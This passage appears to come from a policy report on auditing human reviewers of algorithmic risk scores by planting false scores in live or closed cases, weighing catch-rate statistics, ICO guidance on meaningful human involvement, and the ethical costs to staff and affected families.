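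A team's average catch rate of 50% could mean that everyone catches half the errors, or that half the staff catch all of them and the rest catch none. Planting even a few errors per person can distinguish these extremes. Suppose 20 reviewers see five planted errors each. If the team is split, all 20 will catch either all five or none, but if each reviewer has an even chance of catching any one error, only about one of the 20 will.

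The planted errors need to vary. Showing the same five errors to 20 people produces 100 results, but those results are weak evidence of how the team would handle a different error.

Such a test also measures something different from what the law requires. Under the ICO's existing guidance, a tool counts as decision support only if human involvement is meaningful in *every* decision, whereas a test gives only the share of planted errors that people catch. If a team catches 70% of them, nobody can tell from this which of its ordinary decisions involved real judgment, though a catch rate near zero on easy errors would be strong evidence of a problem.

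### Objections from staff and from the people affected

Planting errors means deceiving staff, at least briefly. Airports limit the deception by telling screeners that tests happen, but not when, and by revealing each test immediately. Other employers could do the same, and could agree with staff beforehand not to discipline anyone over the results. Disciplining individuals based on such small samples would also be unfair.

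Reviewers who expect tests will probably check more carefully. This is a serious flaw in a one-off audit, because they may become less careful once it ends. In a permanent programme, the extra care is much of the benefit, as long as reviewers don't learn to recognise the tests. If every planted error is a score calculated without earlier reports, for example, they may start counting earlier reports and stop reading the rest of the file.

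Monitoring can also backfire. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes employment offices in Poland where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them not to correct the algorithm's profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. Planted errors would instead push reviewers to override suggestions just in case. If the tests led reviewers to override one more sound suggestion in every 100, then over 10,000 cases with 100 planted errors, about 99 more people would get a worse decision. This harm could easily outweigh the benefit if the tool rarely fails.

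Staff might also lose trust in a sound tool, since people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Revealing the test should help, because reviewers then know that the organisation planted the error. But they may then dismiss a real fault as another test. The organisation can reduce this risk by telling them every time whether the error they caught was planted. If it wasn't, the case should go to the people who maintain the software. With that arrangement, Allegheny County might have discovered the fault in its software much sooner.

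The most serious objection concerns the people whose cases carry the false suggestions. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unethical to run a trial that fed hotline workers false risk scores, and interception only partly answers their objection. If a hotline plants 100 errors a year and the hold fails once in every 200 planted cases, it will fail about once every two years. If screeners catch half of the errors, one family about every four years will get a wrong decision because of the test. The hotline could plant only errors that overstate the risk, so that a failure leads to a needless visit rather than leaving a child in danger, but the test would then not show how often screeners make the errors of omission that worry the hotline most.

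Respondents to the Dutch consultation raised a different concern, that organisations will blame individual reviewers for problems that come from broader choices. A team that misses most planted errors may have too many cases. Managers could test this by lowering the caseload for a random half of the team and comparing the two halves' catch rates. This would be a better use of planted errors than ranking staff.

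### Replaying closed cases

An organisation can avoid most of the risk by using cases it has already closed. It removes names, restores each file to the way it looked on the day of the decision, and gives the files to reviewers who didn't work on them. A random half of the reviewers see the correct score and the rest see an altered one. No decision depends on their answers, so the organisation doesn't have to intercept mistakes before they take effect.

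Replay also produces more data. If 20 reviewers judge ten closed cases each and half of the scores are wrong, the organisation gets 100 planted errors within a few days instead of five weeks. It can make the errors as serious as it likes, and measure directly how scores affect judgments by showing different people the same case with different scores. The organisation should still tell reviewers roughly how many scores are wrong, because otherwise they may sensibly trust the tool more than its accuracy in the exercise justifies.

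The drawback of replay is that reviewers know the cases aren't live. They may concentrate harder because someone is watching, or less because nobody will get hurt. A closed file also leaves out whatever the original screener heard on the phone and didn't write down, so reviewers have less information to help them spot a wrong score. An organisation could check how much these differences matter by planting a few easy errors in live work and comparing the catch rates. For a hotline or a probation service, it seems sensible to start with replay and move to live cases only if the interception works reliably on harmless ones.

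No organisation appears to have published results from planting wrong advice in its own staff's live cases, and neither regulator points to one that has. Airports have a good reason for secrecy, because publishing their detection rates would help smugglers. A hotline or a benefits office has less justification, but it still has a motive, because a low detection rate would be embarrassing and could become evidence that decisions it describes as human are, in the ICO's terms, solely automated.
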